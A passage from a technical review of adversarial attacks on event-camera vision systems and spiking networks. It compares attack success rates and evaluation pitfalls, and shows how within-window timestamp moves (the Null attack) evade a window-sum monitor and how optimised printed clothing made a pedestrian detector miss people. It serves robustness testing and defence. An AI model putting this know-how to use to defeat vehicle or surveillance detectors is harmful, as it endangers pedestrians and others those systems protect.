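|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted times and null events | N-Caltech101 | Any | 97.95% | Shifts up to 10–20% of the recording, plus new events |
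| SpikeFool | N-MNIST | Any | 99.53% | Median of 256 cells |
| SpikeFool | DVS128 Gesture | Any | 99.87% | Median of 200 cells |
| Raw-event probabilities | N-MNIST | Chosen | 53–79% | 16% of events |
| Raw-event probabilities | DVS128 Gesture | Chosen | 62–87% | 19% of events |
| Sparse dynamic attack | CIFAR10-DVS | Any | 82% | Fewer than 800 cells |
| MA-ADV | All three above except CIFAR10-DVS | Any | 100% | Small average distance, no limit on events moved |

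Nobody can rank these attacks by success rate, because the goals and models differ and the last column contains five kinds of measurement. Ren and colleagues nevertheless compare their 100 percent with Lee and Myung's 97.74 percent for shifted times on one model and SpikeFool's 99.88 percent. Those two figures come from different networks and budgets, so the comparison shows very little. Lee and Myung also do not say whether their rate includes recordings that the model got wrong before the attack.

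The budget alone can change the result completely. The 2025 study tested the sparse dynamic attack on 100 correctly classified recordings from each dataset:

| Dataset | Fewer than 200 cells changed | Fewer than 800 | No fixed limit | Median change with no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-MNIST | 63% | 99% | 100% | 171 |
| DVS128 Gesture | 21% | 52% | 100% | 769.5 |
| CIFAR10-DVS | 38% | 82% | 100% | 303 |

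The same gesture model under the same attack could be reported as 21, 52 or 100 percent vulnerable. In a test with 100 recordings, the results of two attacks can also differ by ten percentage points by chance.

An attack size given as a percentage needs a stated denominator, such as the events in the recording or the cells in the input grid. The 2025 study's figure of 0.24 percent for 800 cells is correct, because ten frames of 128 by 128 pixels with two polarities contain 327,680 cells, but most of those cells are empty. The 903 events added on the Speck2b chip were 9.3 percent of the events in a typical recording, but they would be 0.03 percent of the cells in a grid with 100 time bins at the same resolution. Counting cells can also understate the attacker's work. If a cell holds a 1 because five events fell into it, changing it to 0 means deleting all five.

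The measure also favours some kinds of attack over others. Moving every event by a microsecond is negligible as a distance, but it reaches any limit on the number of altered events. *Time Is All It Takes* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which studies changes to timing alone, therefore sets separate limits on the largest shift, the total shift and the number of events moved.

A sensible limit on alterations is based on what the system can detect. If its software rejects events at the same pixel that are closer together than the refractory period, the test should not contain any. Lee and Myung apply a simple limit of this kind by requiring a minimum time between new events at the same pixel. If an alarm sounds when the event rate rises by 10 percent, the assessor can allow additions up to that level. For other systems, the limit can be based on the ordinary difference between two recordings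 of the same scene, because a smaller alteration is hard to detect by counting events.

An assessor can measure accuracy at several limits on how much a recording may be altered, and note the smallest change that causes each error. The assessor should report the events added, removed and moved as counts and as shares of the original events. For a car, the final measure should be missed pedestrians and false alarms.

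### What adversarial training costs

Adversarial training adds altered recordings to the training data so that the model learns to answer them correctly. Lee and Myung trained the network with five time bins this way. Its accuracy on unaltered recordings fell from 84.99 to 80.67 percent. Its accuracy rose from 2.99 to 52.79 percent on recordings with shifted event times, and from 0 to 22.86 percent on recordings with both shifted and added events.

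Büchel and colleagues trained with TRADES, which penalises a model when its outputs for a clean recording and an altered version differ. A weight sets the strength of the penalty. They made the altered recordings for training with a fast version of PGD, then tested the gesture network with SpikeFool.

| Weight of the penalty | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Median events changed |
|---|---|---|---|
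| 0 (ordinary training) | 79.23% | 98.19% | 438 |
| 0.01 | 81.36% | 98.78% | 511 |
| 0.05 | 75.27% | 97.65% | 1,434 |
| 0.1 | 73.16% | 95.46% | 1,316 |

The training barely changed the attack's success rate, because SpikeFool continues until it finds a solution, however large. At the two higher weights, however, the attacker needed about three times as many events, as the last column shows. A system that limits or monitors the number of events could take advantage of this. The highest weight looks like a poor choice, since it lowered accuracy by two points more than a weight of 0.05 did, and the attacker needed slightly fewer events.

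Ren and colleagues tested three filters from point-cloud research. One removes outlying points, one drops points at random, and one removes noise and then fills in new points. For the most resistant network, the filters reduced MA-ADV's success rate from 100 percent to between 16 and 62 percent. The attack did not account for the filters, but an attacker who knew about them could design one that does. The results omit accuracy on clean recordings after filtering, so the filters' effect on it is unknown.

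### When a weak attack makes a model look robust

A low success rate can mean that the model resists attacks or that the attack is poor. With spiking networks, an unsuitable surrogate gradient often produces a poor attack. The 2025 study ran the sparse dynamic attack on the same N-MNIST model with the same 200-cell limit, but calculated the gradient in four ways and got success rates of 9, 22, 23 and 63 percent. The surrogate used to train the model gave 23 percent, so even an assessor who has the developer's code may badly underestimate the risk.

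The differences are even larger for still images. On one spiking network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, repeated attacks with the same limit succeeded 2.84 percent of the time with one gradient method and 100 percent with another. The differences were smaller on CIFAR10-DVS with whole-number counts as input, where four methods succeeded between 37 and 46 percent of the time and the bell-shaped surrogate was not the best.

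The problem also affects tests of defences. In the 2025 study, adversarial training on small photographs lowered one network's clean accuracy from 94.72 to 90.65 percent. That network gave wrong answers in 28 percent of cases when the attack used its training surrogate, and in 62 percent when the attack used the bell-shaped surrogate with the same limit. In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that their stronger attack also raised success rates across several kinds of adversarial training, network and neuron. They conclude that researchers have significantly overestimated the robustness of current spiking networks.

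Some defences need particular care in testing. *MPD-SGR* (2025) trains a network so that fewer neurons have totals in the range where the surrogate is above zero. This is meant to make the output less sensitive to altered input, but it may also leave fewer neurons through which an attacker can calculate how to alter the input. A test with the same surrogate cannot separate the two effects. An assessor could repeat the test with wider surrogate curves and with an attack that flips events and measures the error directly.

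Rounding can also make an attack fail. SpikeFool at first succeeded on only 12.9 percent of 100 N-MNIST recordings, because its last steps towards the wrong answer were too small to make any neuron fire. After Büchel and colleagues set a minimum step size, the success rate exceeded 99 percent.

Other groups have had mixed results with the same attack. In tests by Yao and colleagues, SpikeFool succeeded only 13 to 40 percent of the time, partly because it had to produce a specific wrong answer. In the 2025 study, where any wrong answer counted, it succeeded 69 to 100 percent of the time. Researchers want to show that their own method is better and may spend less effort tuning rival methods, so an assessor shouldn't dismiss an attack because of a low score in a competitor's paper.

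A simple way to check an attack is to run it with no limit on how much it can change a recording. The attacker could then replace the whole recording with one from another class, so a working attack should succeed on practically every recording. SpikeFool's 69 percent success rate on DVS128 Gesture was measured without a fixed limit, so the other 31 percent are failures of its search and don't show whether the model could resist a better one.

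Lee and Myung's results show that when two models are tested at only one attack budget, the choice of budget can change which model looks more robust. The table gives the success rate of attacks that only shift event timestamps, for different limits on the shift.

| Time bins in the grid | Shift up to 5% of the recording | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95.11% | 95.50% | 93.40% | 94.96% | 90.66% |
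| 5 | 90.56% | 94.74% | 95.49% | 96.13% | 94.83% |
| 1 | 62.61% | 86.01% | 93.63% | 95.96% | 98.05% |

The network with one time bin looks by far the most robust at 5 percent but is the most vulnerable at 25 percent. For the network with ten bins, a larger limit sometimes makes the attack less successful, although every small shift is still allowed. Lee and Myung explain that the camera repeats its movement in these recordings, so a large shift can move an event into another bin where the same pixel was active anyway. A stronger search would keep the smaller shift when it works better. If success falls as the limit grows, an assessor should therefore improve the attack before drawing conclusions about the model.

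## Testing against changes in timing alone

All the pixels in a video frame usually share one timestamp, so an attacker who tampers with a video's timing can do little more than delay, drop or reorder whole frames. In an event recording, every event has its own timestamp, so an attacker can move one event in time without changing its pixel, its polarity or any neighbouring event. Each pixel still has the same number of ON and OFF events over the whole recording, so an alarm based only on those counts won't go off. Two attacks from 2026 change only timestamps. One limits how many events it moves and how far, and the other also hides the moves from a monitor that counts events over time windows.

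### How many events move, and how far

Yu and colleagues attacked spiking networks that read each recording as a grid with ten time bins. Each cell in the grid holds the events of one polarity at one pixel in one bin. The attack moves all the events in a filled cell together to an empty bin at the same pixel. They tested it on binary grids, which show only whether a cell had any events, and on count grids, which show how many it had.

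If the attack moves three cells by 1, 1 and 4 bins, the largest shift is 4, the total shift is 6 and the number of cells moved is 3. Yu and colleagues limit one of these at a time. A limit on the number of cells, for example, still lets a few events move from one end of the recording to the other.

The table gives the attack success rates against one spiking network, VGGSNN, on the DVS128 Gesture recordings it originally classified correctly. An attack succeeds if the network gives any wrong answer.

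| Limit | Yes/no grid | Count grid |
|---|---|---|
| Largest shift of 1 bin | 96.4% | 65.9% |
| Largest shift of 3 bins | 100% | 85.0% |
| Total shift of 8,000 bins | 98.5% | 55.0% |
| 1,000 cells moved | 55.8% | 21.6% |
| 2,000 cells moved | 87.2% | 40.7% |
| 4,000 cells moved | 98.9% | 67.4% |

On the yes/no grid, 4,000 cells are 2.45 percent of the filled cells in a gesture recording. The paper's headline result is over 90 percent success with fewer than 2 percent of filled cells moved. Of the limits tested, this holds only at 2,000 cells, and only for one of the three networks, which reached 90.9 percent. The other two reached 87.2 and 67.9 percent.

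The count grid is more robust at every limit in the table. Yu and colleagues explain that a network trained on a yes/no grid learns to rely on whether a cell is filled, and moving a cell's contents changes this for both the cell they leave and the cell they enter. Counts change more gradually from bin to bin, so the network tolerates small shifts better. Accuracy on unaltered gestures was almost the same with both grids (95.1 and 94.8 percent), so a developer would lose very little accuracy on this dataset by keeping the counts.

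In the paper's own comparison, the timing attack did better on VGGSNN than the sparse dynamic attack from the last section, with 98.9 percent against 85.0 at a limit of 4,000. But each move empties one cell and fills another, so 4,000 moves can change 8,000 cells, twice as many as the sparse attack could change. With 2,000 moves, the timing attack reaches 87.2 percent, about level with the sparse attack's 85.0. On a second network, 2,000 moves give the timing attack 67.9 percent, against 91.2 for the sparse attack. Changing only the timing is therefore a serious attack, but these results don't show that it is stronger than adding and deleting events.

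Forcing a particular wrong answer was much harder. With randomly chosen targets and the count grid, the timing attack succeeded 15.7 percent of the time with 4,000 cells and 30.8 percent with 12,000. Yu and colleagues consider the difficulty inherent, because the sparse dynamic attack levelled off at about 34 percent even with no limit. But by the no-limit check from the last section, that result is mostly a sign that the search failed.

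### Comparison with ordinary timing noise

Yu and colleagues argue that their alterations are realistic because real sensors also produce inexact timestamps. The size of the shifts makes this doubtful, because each of the ten bins lasts 30 milliseconds in N-MNIST and about 0.7 seconds in the gesture recordings, which average nearly 7 seconds.

Sensor delays are usually far shorter. The readout adds tens of nanoseconds to an isolated event, and *Characterization of Event-Based Vision Sensors for High-Speed Optical Instrumentation* reports that events from many rows are spread out further in time because the sensor reads the rows one after another. The pixel is slower. Qin and colleagues give typical delays of a few milliseconds at normal settings and several to a few hundred microseconds at fast ones. *Event Guided Depth Sensing* (2021) gives a wider range of average delays, from a few microseconds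 to hundreds of milliseconds, depending on the settings, the manufacturing process and the light.

A slow sensor in dim light might delay events by 30 milliseconds, but the delays would tend to be similar across neighbouring pixels, and no pixel can produce an event before the change that triggers it. The attack tends to move ON events later and OFF events earlier. A monitor could check for that pattern, although an attacker who knew about the monitor could probably avoid it.

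### Training and filtering against moved events

Yu and colleagues also trained VGGSNN on retimed gestures. The table compares an ordinarily trained version of the network with one trained against a total shift of 8,000 bins, both using the count grid. The ordinary version's accuracy under attack follows from its clean accuracy and the success rates above.

| Test recordings | Ordinary training | Training on retimed gestures |
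|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 94.8% | 68.8% |
| Largest shift of 1 bin | 32% | 41% |
| Total shift of 8,000 bins | 43% | 55% |
| 4,000 cells moved | 31% | 56% |

The training lowered accuracy on unaltered gestures by 26 points and raised accuracy under attack by 8 to 25 points, so it does more harm than good unless attacks are common. With the yes/no grid, accuracy on unaltered gestures fell to between 23 and 48 percent, depending on the limit used in training.

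Filters did no better. One imitates a refractory period by randomly dropping events from pixels that have fired recently. When it dropped such events with a probability of 20 percent, clean accuracy on the yes/no grid fell from 95.1 to 49.0 percent, and an attack that moved 4,000 cells still succeeded on 87.2 percent of the recordings that the network got right. The network had apparently not been retrained on filtered input, so a developer who retrained it may lose less accuracy.

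The tests also suggest that filtering weakens the timing attack less than it does the sparse dynamic attack, but this result is hard to interpret. The sparse attack's success rate fell from 100 to 35.5 percent even though the software smoothed only about one recording in ten, which should have left most of the altered recordings untouched.

### Moves that a window sum cannot show

Null, an attack published in September 2026, exploits a difference in how two programs read the same events. The target model reads fine time bins, while a monitor or a second model reads only the sum over a longer window. Suppose each window covers eight fine bins, and one pixel produces four ON events in a window. If the attacker moves one of them from bin 3 to bin 7, the target model's input changes but the sum is still four.

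| Fine bin | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| After | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Change | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 | 0 | 0 |

The model's input has changed and the monitor's has not. The general statement is short. Let X be the event counts in the fine bins, and let A be the operation that adds up the fine bins in each window, separately for every pixel and polarity. If X′ results from moving events only within their own windows, then

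A(X′) = A(X)

This is true because moving a single event from bin s to bin s′ lowers the count in s by 1 and raises the count in s′ by 1. Both bins belong to the same window, so its sum stays the same, and no other sum includes either bin. The same holds for every further move, so any number of moves leaves all the sums unchanged.

A monitor that reads only A(X) therefore receives the same input before and after the attack, so training cannot help it detect the attack.

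An attacker can change eight bins in eight independent ways. If the changes must add up to zero, the first seven determine the eighth, so seven ways remain. A method that uses only the sum therefore cannot detect changes in seven eighths, or 87.5 percent, of the dimensions. This percentage does not measure how often attacks succeed. Real attacks are also more constrained, because they must move whole events and a bin cannot hold fewer than zero.

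### What the hidden moves did to four networks

The researchers divided each DVS128 Gesture recording into 160 fine bins and 20 windows. Null uses the model's derivatives to find the most damaging moves within the windows, and it moves each event at most once. The table shows its success with up to 10 percent of events moved. The results are averaged over three training runs of each network and include only recordings that the network classified correctly before the attack.

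| Network | Null | Random moves |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional spiking network | 81.6% | 0.6% |
| SEW-ResNet, a spiking network with shortcut connections | 34.1% | 0.8% |
| Event Transformer, an attention network without spikes | 51.0% | 1.1% |
| Gated recurrent unit (GRU), a recurrent network without spikes | 98.7% | 2.2% |

The random moves show that the damage comes from the choice of events. For the GRU and the Event Transformer, the control applied the same shifts, in the same directions, to other events in the same recording. For the two spiking networks, it matched only the typical length of the shifts. A developer who tests a model with random timing noise could therefore conclude that it is safe when a chosen set of equally small shifts would defeat it.

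The most vulnerable network in the table has no spiking neurons, so the weakness comes from reading fine timing, not from spikes. A second search method, restricted to the same hidden moves, succeeded on 84.5 percent of gestures against the convolutional spiking network, so the result does not depend on one search method.

Two other figures for this type of network come from different tests. The 93.4 percent figure is for CIFAR10-DVS, where random moves also did more harm, at 8.6 percent. The 74.9 percent figure is for gestures, but it comes from only the first of the three training runs. The researchers used that run for several of the window tests below.

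On N-MNIST, attacks under the same 10 percent limit succeeded only 4.1 percent of the time against the convolutional spiking network and 61.2 percent of the time against the GRU. The N-MNIST windows last only 20 milliseconds, which leaves less room to move events, and the digits can be recognised from their shapes with hardly any timing information.

The researchers also trained a model that reads only the 20 window sums. It classified 93.8 percent of unaltered gestures correctly, compared with about 90 percent for the convolutional spiking network, and Null could not change its output. For these gestures, using fine timing did not improve accuracy and made the attack possible, so a developer should check that fine timing improves results before using it. A model that reads sums is still vulnerable to attacks that move events from one window to another.

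### Shifting the monitor's windows

The attacker can be sure of keeping the sums unchanged only for the windows they planned for. If the monitor starts its windows four bins later, a boundary falls between bins 4 and 5 of the example. The event that moved from bin 3 to bin 7 now crosses that boundary, so one sum falls by 1 and the next rises by 1. An event that moved from bin 5 to bin 7 would still leave the sums unchanged.

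When the researchers applied this shift to Null's altered gestures, the old and new sums differed by a total of 13.7 percent of the number of events. Each event that crosses a boundary counts twice, once where it leaves and once where it arrives, so moving 10 percent of events can produce a difference of at most 20 percent. At least two thirds of the moved events therefore crossed a boundary.

An attacker who knows about the extra windows can plan for them too. The researchers gave the monitor a second set of windows starting two bins later, then a third starting four bins later, and had Null keep all the sums unchanged. These results are for the first training run.

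| Windows the attack must satisfy | Hidden dimensions | Convolutional spiking network | SEW-ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| One set | 87.5% | 74.9% | 38.0% |
| Two sets | 75.0% | 61.9% | 29.5% |
| Three sets | 62.5% | 37.2% | 20.7% |

With three sets, boundaries divide every eight bins into stretches of two, two and four, and an event can move only within its own stretch. Each stretch fixes one sum, so five of the eight dimensions remain hidden.

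The attack's success rate against the GRU stayed close to 100 percent throughout. Another test suggests that this is because very short moves are enough to fool the GRU. When the researchers let each event move by only one fine bin, about 42 milliseconds on average, Null still succeeded against the GRU 98.7 percent of the time, while its success against the convolutional spiking network fell to 34.7 percent. Shorter stretches thus protect a model only if fooling it takes long moves.

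An attacker cannot hide moves between bins from a monitor that reads the same fine bins as the model. The monitor still has to recognise tampering without the original recording for comparison, which is a harder problem. The researchers tested this with a detector trained only on clean gestures and set to a nominal false-alarm rate of 5 percent. The attack by Yu and colleagues, adapted to the same test, moved nearly all its events across window boundaries and so visibly changed the window sums, but it still fooled the model without setting off the detector in 98.6 percent of cases. Null did so in 79.9 percent. The raw-event attack by Yao and colleagues succeeded in only 36.1 percent, because the detector caught it much more often.

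### Windows of random length

A defender can also vary the length of the windows unpredictably. Suppose an attacker slightly raises and lowers the event rate at a pixel 50 times a second. Every 20-millisecond window contains one full cycle, so the rise and fall cancel in the sum. A leaky neuron whose total decays with a time constant of 4 milliseconds still responds to this rhythm at 62 percent of full strength. In a window of 17 or 23 milliseconds, the rise and fall don't fully cancel, so the sum changes. Switching between 20 and 40 milliseconds would not help, because both contain a whole number of cycles.

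About 97.5 percent of random window schedules revealed a change in the gestures that Null had altered, in the sense that the sums differed from those of the original recording. A monitor in use would not have that recording to compare against. In a separate simulation, the researchers tested actual detection by measuring how often a detector scored an altered stream higher than a clean one. When window lengths varied by up to 25 percent, a detector that used the actual lengths did so 97 percent of the time, and with 40 percent variation it did so 99.9 percent of the time. A detector that ignored the actual lengths did no better than guessing, which gives 50 percent.

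That detector had an advantage because it searched for a single known rhythm. Null's moves follow no fixed rhythm and would probably be harder to find. The defence also requires the system to record each window's length for the detector while keeping future lengths unpredictable to an attacker. The researchers did not retrain the target models on random windows, so the effect on their accuracy is unknown.

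### How far the results reach

Both attacks alter recorded data after the sensor has produced it, and neither study changed a scene or a light to produce the new timing. Each attack needs the whole recording because it compares all the possible moves. On a fast graphics processor, Null took between 0.3 and 1.5 seconds per recording in a test with 200 kinds of human action. As with the attacks in the last section, stored files are therefore a more plausible target than a live stream. Stored files include training files, where timing can also serve as the trigger for a backdoor.

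In the first training run on gestures, Null moved events by an average of 180 milliseconds, and the attack by Yu and colleagues moved them by 277. A car at 60 km/h travels 3 metres in 180 milliseconds. When the researchers counted only alterations with an average shift of 100 milliseconds or less, Null's success rate fell from 74.9 to 1.7 percent. The lower figure makes the model look safer than it is, because Null had not been constrained to keep its shifts short. In the one-bin test, where it was, it succeeded 34.7 percent of the time with shifts of about 42 milliseconds. An assessor who wants to know whether small shifts are dangerous should therefore set the limit before running the attack and state it in milliseconds as well as in bins.

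The shifts were smallest on N-MNIST, where one fine bin lasts 2 milliseconds. When Null moved 10 percent of events by at most one bin each, it still fooled the GRU 48.1 percent of the time. A pixel in dim light can be late by that much, so a limit based on the sensor's normal delays would not exclude this attack.

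## Testing against clothing and lights in the scene

The attacks in the last two sections edit recordings directly. An attacker who can only change the scene in front of the lens must affect the recording through the sensor's pixels, which respond only to changes in brightness. Some well-known attacks on ordinary cameras depend on information these pixels don't record, but moving patterns and fast lights can still change the recording greatly.

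### Attacks that rely on exposures

Many ordinary cameras have a rolling shutter, which exposes the rows of an image one after another. Sayles, Hooda and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Perturbations*, used this to fool an image classifier with a lamp that flickered too fast for people to see. Each row caught a different part of the flicker, so an object that looked evenly lit to a person had stripes across it in the picture. In simplified form, the brightness of row y is

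brightness(y) = A + S · g(y)

Here A is what the row records under ambient light alone, S is what the lamp adds at full strength, and g(y) is the lamp's average strength, from 0 to 1, during that row's exposure.

Sayles and colleagues calculated a flicker whose stripes made the classifier give a chosen wrong answer. For example, it labelled a coffee mug as perfume, and the success rate for the mug reached 84 percent. The attack worked best with exposures shorter than 1/750 of a second. *Imperceptible CMOS camera dazzle for adversarial attacks on deep neural networks* (2023), which describes similar stripes produced by a laser aimed at the camera, gives about 30 microseconds as a typical time for reading one row. At that speed and an exposure of 1/750 of a second, rows 45 apart record light from entirely separate moments. With an exposure of 1/30 of a second, the rows would have to be more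 than 1,100 apart, so rows across most of the image average much the same light and the stripes fade.

Later work considered conditions closer to real driving. *They See Me Rollin'* (2021) dropped the assumption that the attacker controls all the lighting. In *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, Gupta and Passerone (2026) describe the GhostStripe attack, which uses LEDs to make cameras misread traffic signs.

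None of these studies tested an event camera, but the attack should not work on one in this form. It relies on a rolling shutter's exposure to turn a pattern in time into a pattern in space, and an event camera has no such exposure. Event cameras do read out rows in turn, which slightly spreads the timestamps of a simultaneous flash, but this would make little difference to a model that sorts events into 5-millisecond bins. With one lamp, an attacker could control when events occur across the lit area, but drawing a shape would take a display, a projector or several lamps.

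A second group of attacks exploits high dynamic range (HDR) processing. To show both bright and dark areas, many cameras take several exposures of different lengths in quick succession and merge them into one image. This works only if the light stays steady across the exposures. In *Lights, Camera, Attack*, Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) used a pulsed light that affects the exposures unequally, so the merging software receives mismatched images.

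The attack's effect on eight cameras depended on each camera's software. On some, the picture went dark even though the attacker had added light. Half of the frames from an iPhone 16 Pro and a third of those from a home security camera turned extremely dark compared with recordings under continuous light. The attack triggered the security camera's low-visibility response in all 10 trials, while continuous light and flashes at random frequencies never triggered it. In a parked test of a driver-assistance device, the area around a traffic cone darkened severely in 23 percent of frames. The attack needs a clear line of sight to the lens and works best at short range, nearly head-on and in dim surroundings.

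An event camera takes no exposures to merge, so it avoids this failure, but it is not immune to pulsed light because the pulses would still produce events. Pairing events with frames brings the weakness back. DAGR, the detector in Gehrig and Scaramuzza's driving study that combines the two, only corrects the image network's detections, so a dark or striped image would probably give it a poor starting point.

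Other attacks rely on how a scene looks rather than on how the camera builds a frame. Gupta and Passerone describe several. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (Karame, Zielinski and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that projects a near-infrared pattern onto an object from a transparent film. The right-hand column of the table is inferred from how event pixels work, not from tests.

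| Attack on an ordinary camera | Likely effect on an event camera |
|---|---|
| A pattern that differs from its background in colour but not in brightness | Almost none |
| Sunlight reflected onto a 30 km/h sign, which the model then reads as 80 | Events along the edge of the bright patch while it or the car moves |
| Patches on a sign that shine only in headlights | Strong edges at night while the car moves |
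| A near-infrared pattern projected onto an object | Events while the pattern moves across the image, unless the lens blocks infrared |
| A false pedestrian shown on an electronic display | Events from movement on the display and perhaps from its flicker |

The last row has some indirect support, because models recognise the objects in N-MNIST, N-Caltech101 and CIFAR10-DVS, which researchers recorded from monitors.

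### Why a bold pattern registers strongly

A printed pattern triggers events only when it moves, and the number of events depends on its contrast. If white paper reflects 80 percent of the light and black ink reflects 5 percent, the ratio is 16 and its natural logarithm is 2.77. With a contrast threshold of 0.2, a pixel can emit 13 events each time a black-and-white edge passes, if it responds fast enough. The 15 percent difference between a coat and a wall in the earlier example produced no events.

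When a person walks past in patterned clothing, the pattern's edges can produce many more events than the body's outline. An attacker can print such a pattern on ordinary paper and needs no electronics or access to the vehicle.

### Clothing that hides a pedestrian

Lin, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on Event-Based Pedestrian Detectors*, tested this on RVT, the recurrent detector described earlier, using the version its developers had trained on the Gen1 driving recordings. They describe their work as the first study of physical attacks on event-based vision. The attack is white-box because it needs the detector's weights.

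Lin and colleagues designed the clothing in simulation. A small network generates a pattern of black and white blocks. Software wraps the pattern around a three-dimensional human figure, animates the figure with recorded human movements and renders a video. A simulator converts the video into events with a contrast threshold of 0.2, and RVT computes from the events a confidence score that a pedestrian is present. Lin and colleagues built every step so that they could trace this score back to each block, then repeatedly changed the blocks to lower it while keeping RVT's weights fixed. They trained on more than 114,000 poses, varying the figure's size and angle so that the pattern would work from more than one viewpoint.

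A detector gives each box a confidence between 0 and 1, and the software discards boxes below a chosen threshold. Lin and colleagues define the attack's success rate as the share of event sequences in which the detector misses the pedestrian. In simulation, with a threshold of 0.25, the detector missed 1.2 percent of sequences when the pedestrian wore plain white, 3.7 percent with plain black, 4.7 percent with a random black-and-white pattern and 63.1 percent with the best optimised pattern. The random pattern also produces many strong edges, so the arrangement of the black and white blocks matters far more than the number of events.

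When the pattern covered only the legs and the rest of the body was white, it hid the figure in 21.9 percent of sequences. On the upper body alone, it hid the figure in 4.7 percent, no more than a random pattern over the whole body. On the arms alone, it did so in 1.2 percent, the same as plain white. Covering both the legs and the upper body hid the figure in 52 percent of sequences. The detector seems to rely heavily on the legs, which move most when a person walks.

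For the physical test, Lin and colleagues enlarged the pattern, printed it on white paper and assembled the pieces into a suit. A fixed DAVIS346 camera recorded people performing the same actions in the suit and in two sets of ordinary clothes. The camera also takes greyscale images, and a separate detector found the people in these images to provide the ground truth. The table shows the share of sequences in which RVT missed the person.

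| Confidence threshold | Ordinary clothes, indoors | Paper suit, indoors | Paper suit, outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 0% | 2.1% | 1.4% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 37.9% | 21.6% |
| 0.25 | 0–4.3% | 74.3% | 46.0% |

Lin and colleagues attribute the weaker result outdoors to more complex, moving backgrounds and changing light.

### How far to trust the clothing result

In the table, the attack almost never succeeds at a threshold of 0.01, but setting the threshold that low may not be a practical defence. Average precision, which also counts false alarms and badly placed boxes, was between 9.1 and 19.2 percent indoors for ordinary clothes and 0.0 percent for the paper suit at all four thresholds. At the lowest threshold, the detector was therefore credited with finding the person in every sequence even though its average precision was zero. Its boxes were probably in the wrong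 place or lost among false ones. A car that acted on every box with a confidence of at least 0.01 might often brake for no reason, though Lin and colleagues do not report how many false alarms each threshold produces.

The detector was also weak before the attack. With ordinary clothes and a threshold of 0.25, its average precision was 14.5 percent for one outfit and 18.0 percent for the other, compared with 50.5 percent for plain white clothes in simulation. RVT had learned from recordings made in moving cars, but the test used recordings of people indoors from a fixed camera of another make. When the detector's confidence score for a person is barely above the threshold, a small reduction is enough to make it miss that person. A detector trained on recordings from the same camera might resist the attack better.

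This may help explain why the attack did better in reality than in simulation (74.3 percent against 63.1 percent), although a printed copy would normally be expected to do worse. The two tests used sequences of different lengths, so they are only loosely comparable. The suit's paper may also have contributed, since it is stiffer than cloth and creases differently when someone walks. Testing a plain white paper suit and one with a random pattern would have shown how much of the effect came from the design. Outdoors, nobody wore ordinary clothes for comparison, so the 46 percent may include people the detector would have missed anyway.

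Lin and colleagues collected only 1,400 consecutive images for each outfit, which is 56 seconds at the camera's 25 images a second. The published percentages fit 140 sequences of ten images indoors and 139 outdoors, so the three main results would be 104 misses out of 140 indoors, 64 out of 139 outdoors, and at most 6 out of 140 for ordinary clothes indoors. The indoor gap is much too large to be chance, but sequences from the same minute resemble one another, and the exact rate could be quite different for another person, room or walking style.

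A missed sequence may also not lead to an accident. In *SoK*, a survey of sensor attacks on self-driving cars, ground robots and drones, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) stress that a sensor error matters only if it survives later stages, such as combining sensors and tracking objects over time. At 25 images a second, each sequence lasts about 0.4 seconds. If misses were independent, the chance of missing someone for five sequences in a row, or 2 seconds, would be 23 percent indoors and 2 percent outdoors. Real misses probably come in runs, which would make long gaps more likely, but a tracker that retains a pedestrian's position after one detection would shorten the gaps. Lin and colleagues tested neither a tracker nor a second sensor, and they attacked only one detector, so it is unknown whether the same suit would work against another detector or one that also uses images.

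Pedestrians more plausibly want to hide from a surveillance system than from a car, and one clear detection by such a system may be enough to defeat the attack. Clothes could also interfere by accident, and Lin and colleagues mention avoiding the manufacture of patterns that cause this. Their random pattern raised the miss rate only from 1.2 to 4.7 percent in simulation, which suggests that ordinary bold clothing is a much smaller problem than an optimised design. A developer can easily test this by adding people in striped and checked clothes to the test recordings.

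A repeat of the experiment should use the product's own sensor, confidence threshold and tracker, and film the same people in clothing of the same material with plain, random and optimised patterns. The results should include false alarms and the longest time the system loses each person, because both affect whether the car stops.

### Light aimed at the scene or the lens

If an attacker's lamp lights a whole scene and changes in strength, every surface it reaches brightens or dims by a similar factor, so the events do not trace objects as events from motion do. They can still obscure a pedestrian's outline or, as the earlier flicker arithmetic showed, fill the readout. A light source within the camera's view gives the attacker more control because it affects particular pixels. Steady ambient light weakens both effects, as it does with mains flicker.

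People may not notice the attack, because event pixels can follow flicker that is far too fast for anyone to see, and silicon sensors also respond to near-infrared light. The anti-flicker filter on the chip removes only some flicker frequencies, so a test that uses only ordinary mains lighting is incomplete.

Büchel and colleagues designed their event patches with this kind of attack in mind, but tested them only in recordings. Two of their findings suggest that the attack would be harder with a real light. The patches worked when placed at random within the area of the gesture, but moving them far away mostly made the network give a different wrong answer, usually the gesture it associated with the new position. Patches with coarser timing also performed much worse on the chip. The original patches used steps of half a millisecond. A lamp could switch that fast, but an event pixel at normal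 settings typically takes a few milliseconds to respond, so the pixels might blur the sequence before it reached the network.

Researchers at Ben-Gurion University (BGU) have since proposed an attack intended for real light. It uses specially designed pulses to disturb the timing of an event camera's output and so mislead a spiking network. *Can invisible physical events easily fool spiking neural networks?* (2025) appeared in *Proceedings of SPIE* in October of that year, and a BGU seminar notice (2025) names Ido Avrahami as the speaker and Adrian Stern as the adviser. The abstract calls the pulses "undetectable", presumably to people, since pulses the sensor could not detect would have no effect.

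The abstract also reports "high success rates", but it gives no figures and doesn't specify which results came from a real lamp and camera and which from simulation. This matters because a simulation can give each pixel exactly the events the attack requires, while a real pulse passes through the lens, mixes with other light and reaches pixels with unequal thresholds. Until figures from a physical test are available, the study gives reason to test light pulses as a threat, but no basis for estimating how often they would succeed. *Flashy Backdoor* (2024) describes how flashing lights can also trigger a backdoor planted during training.

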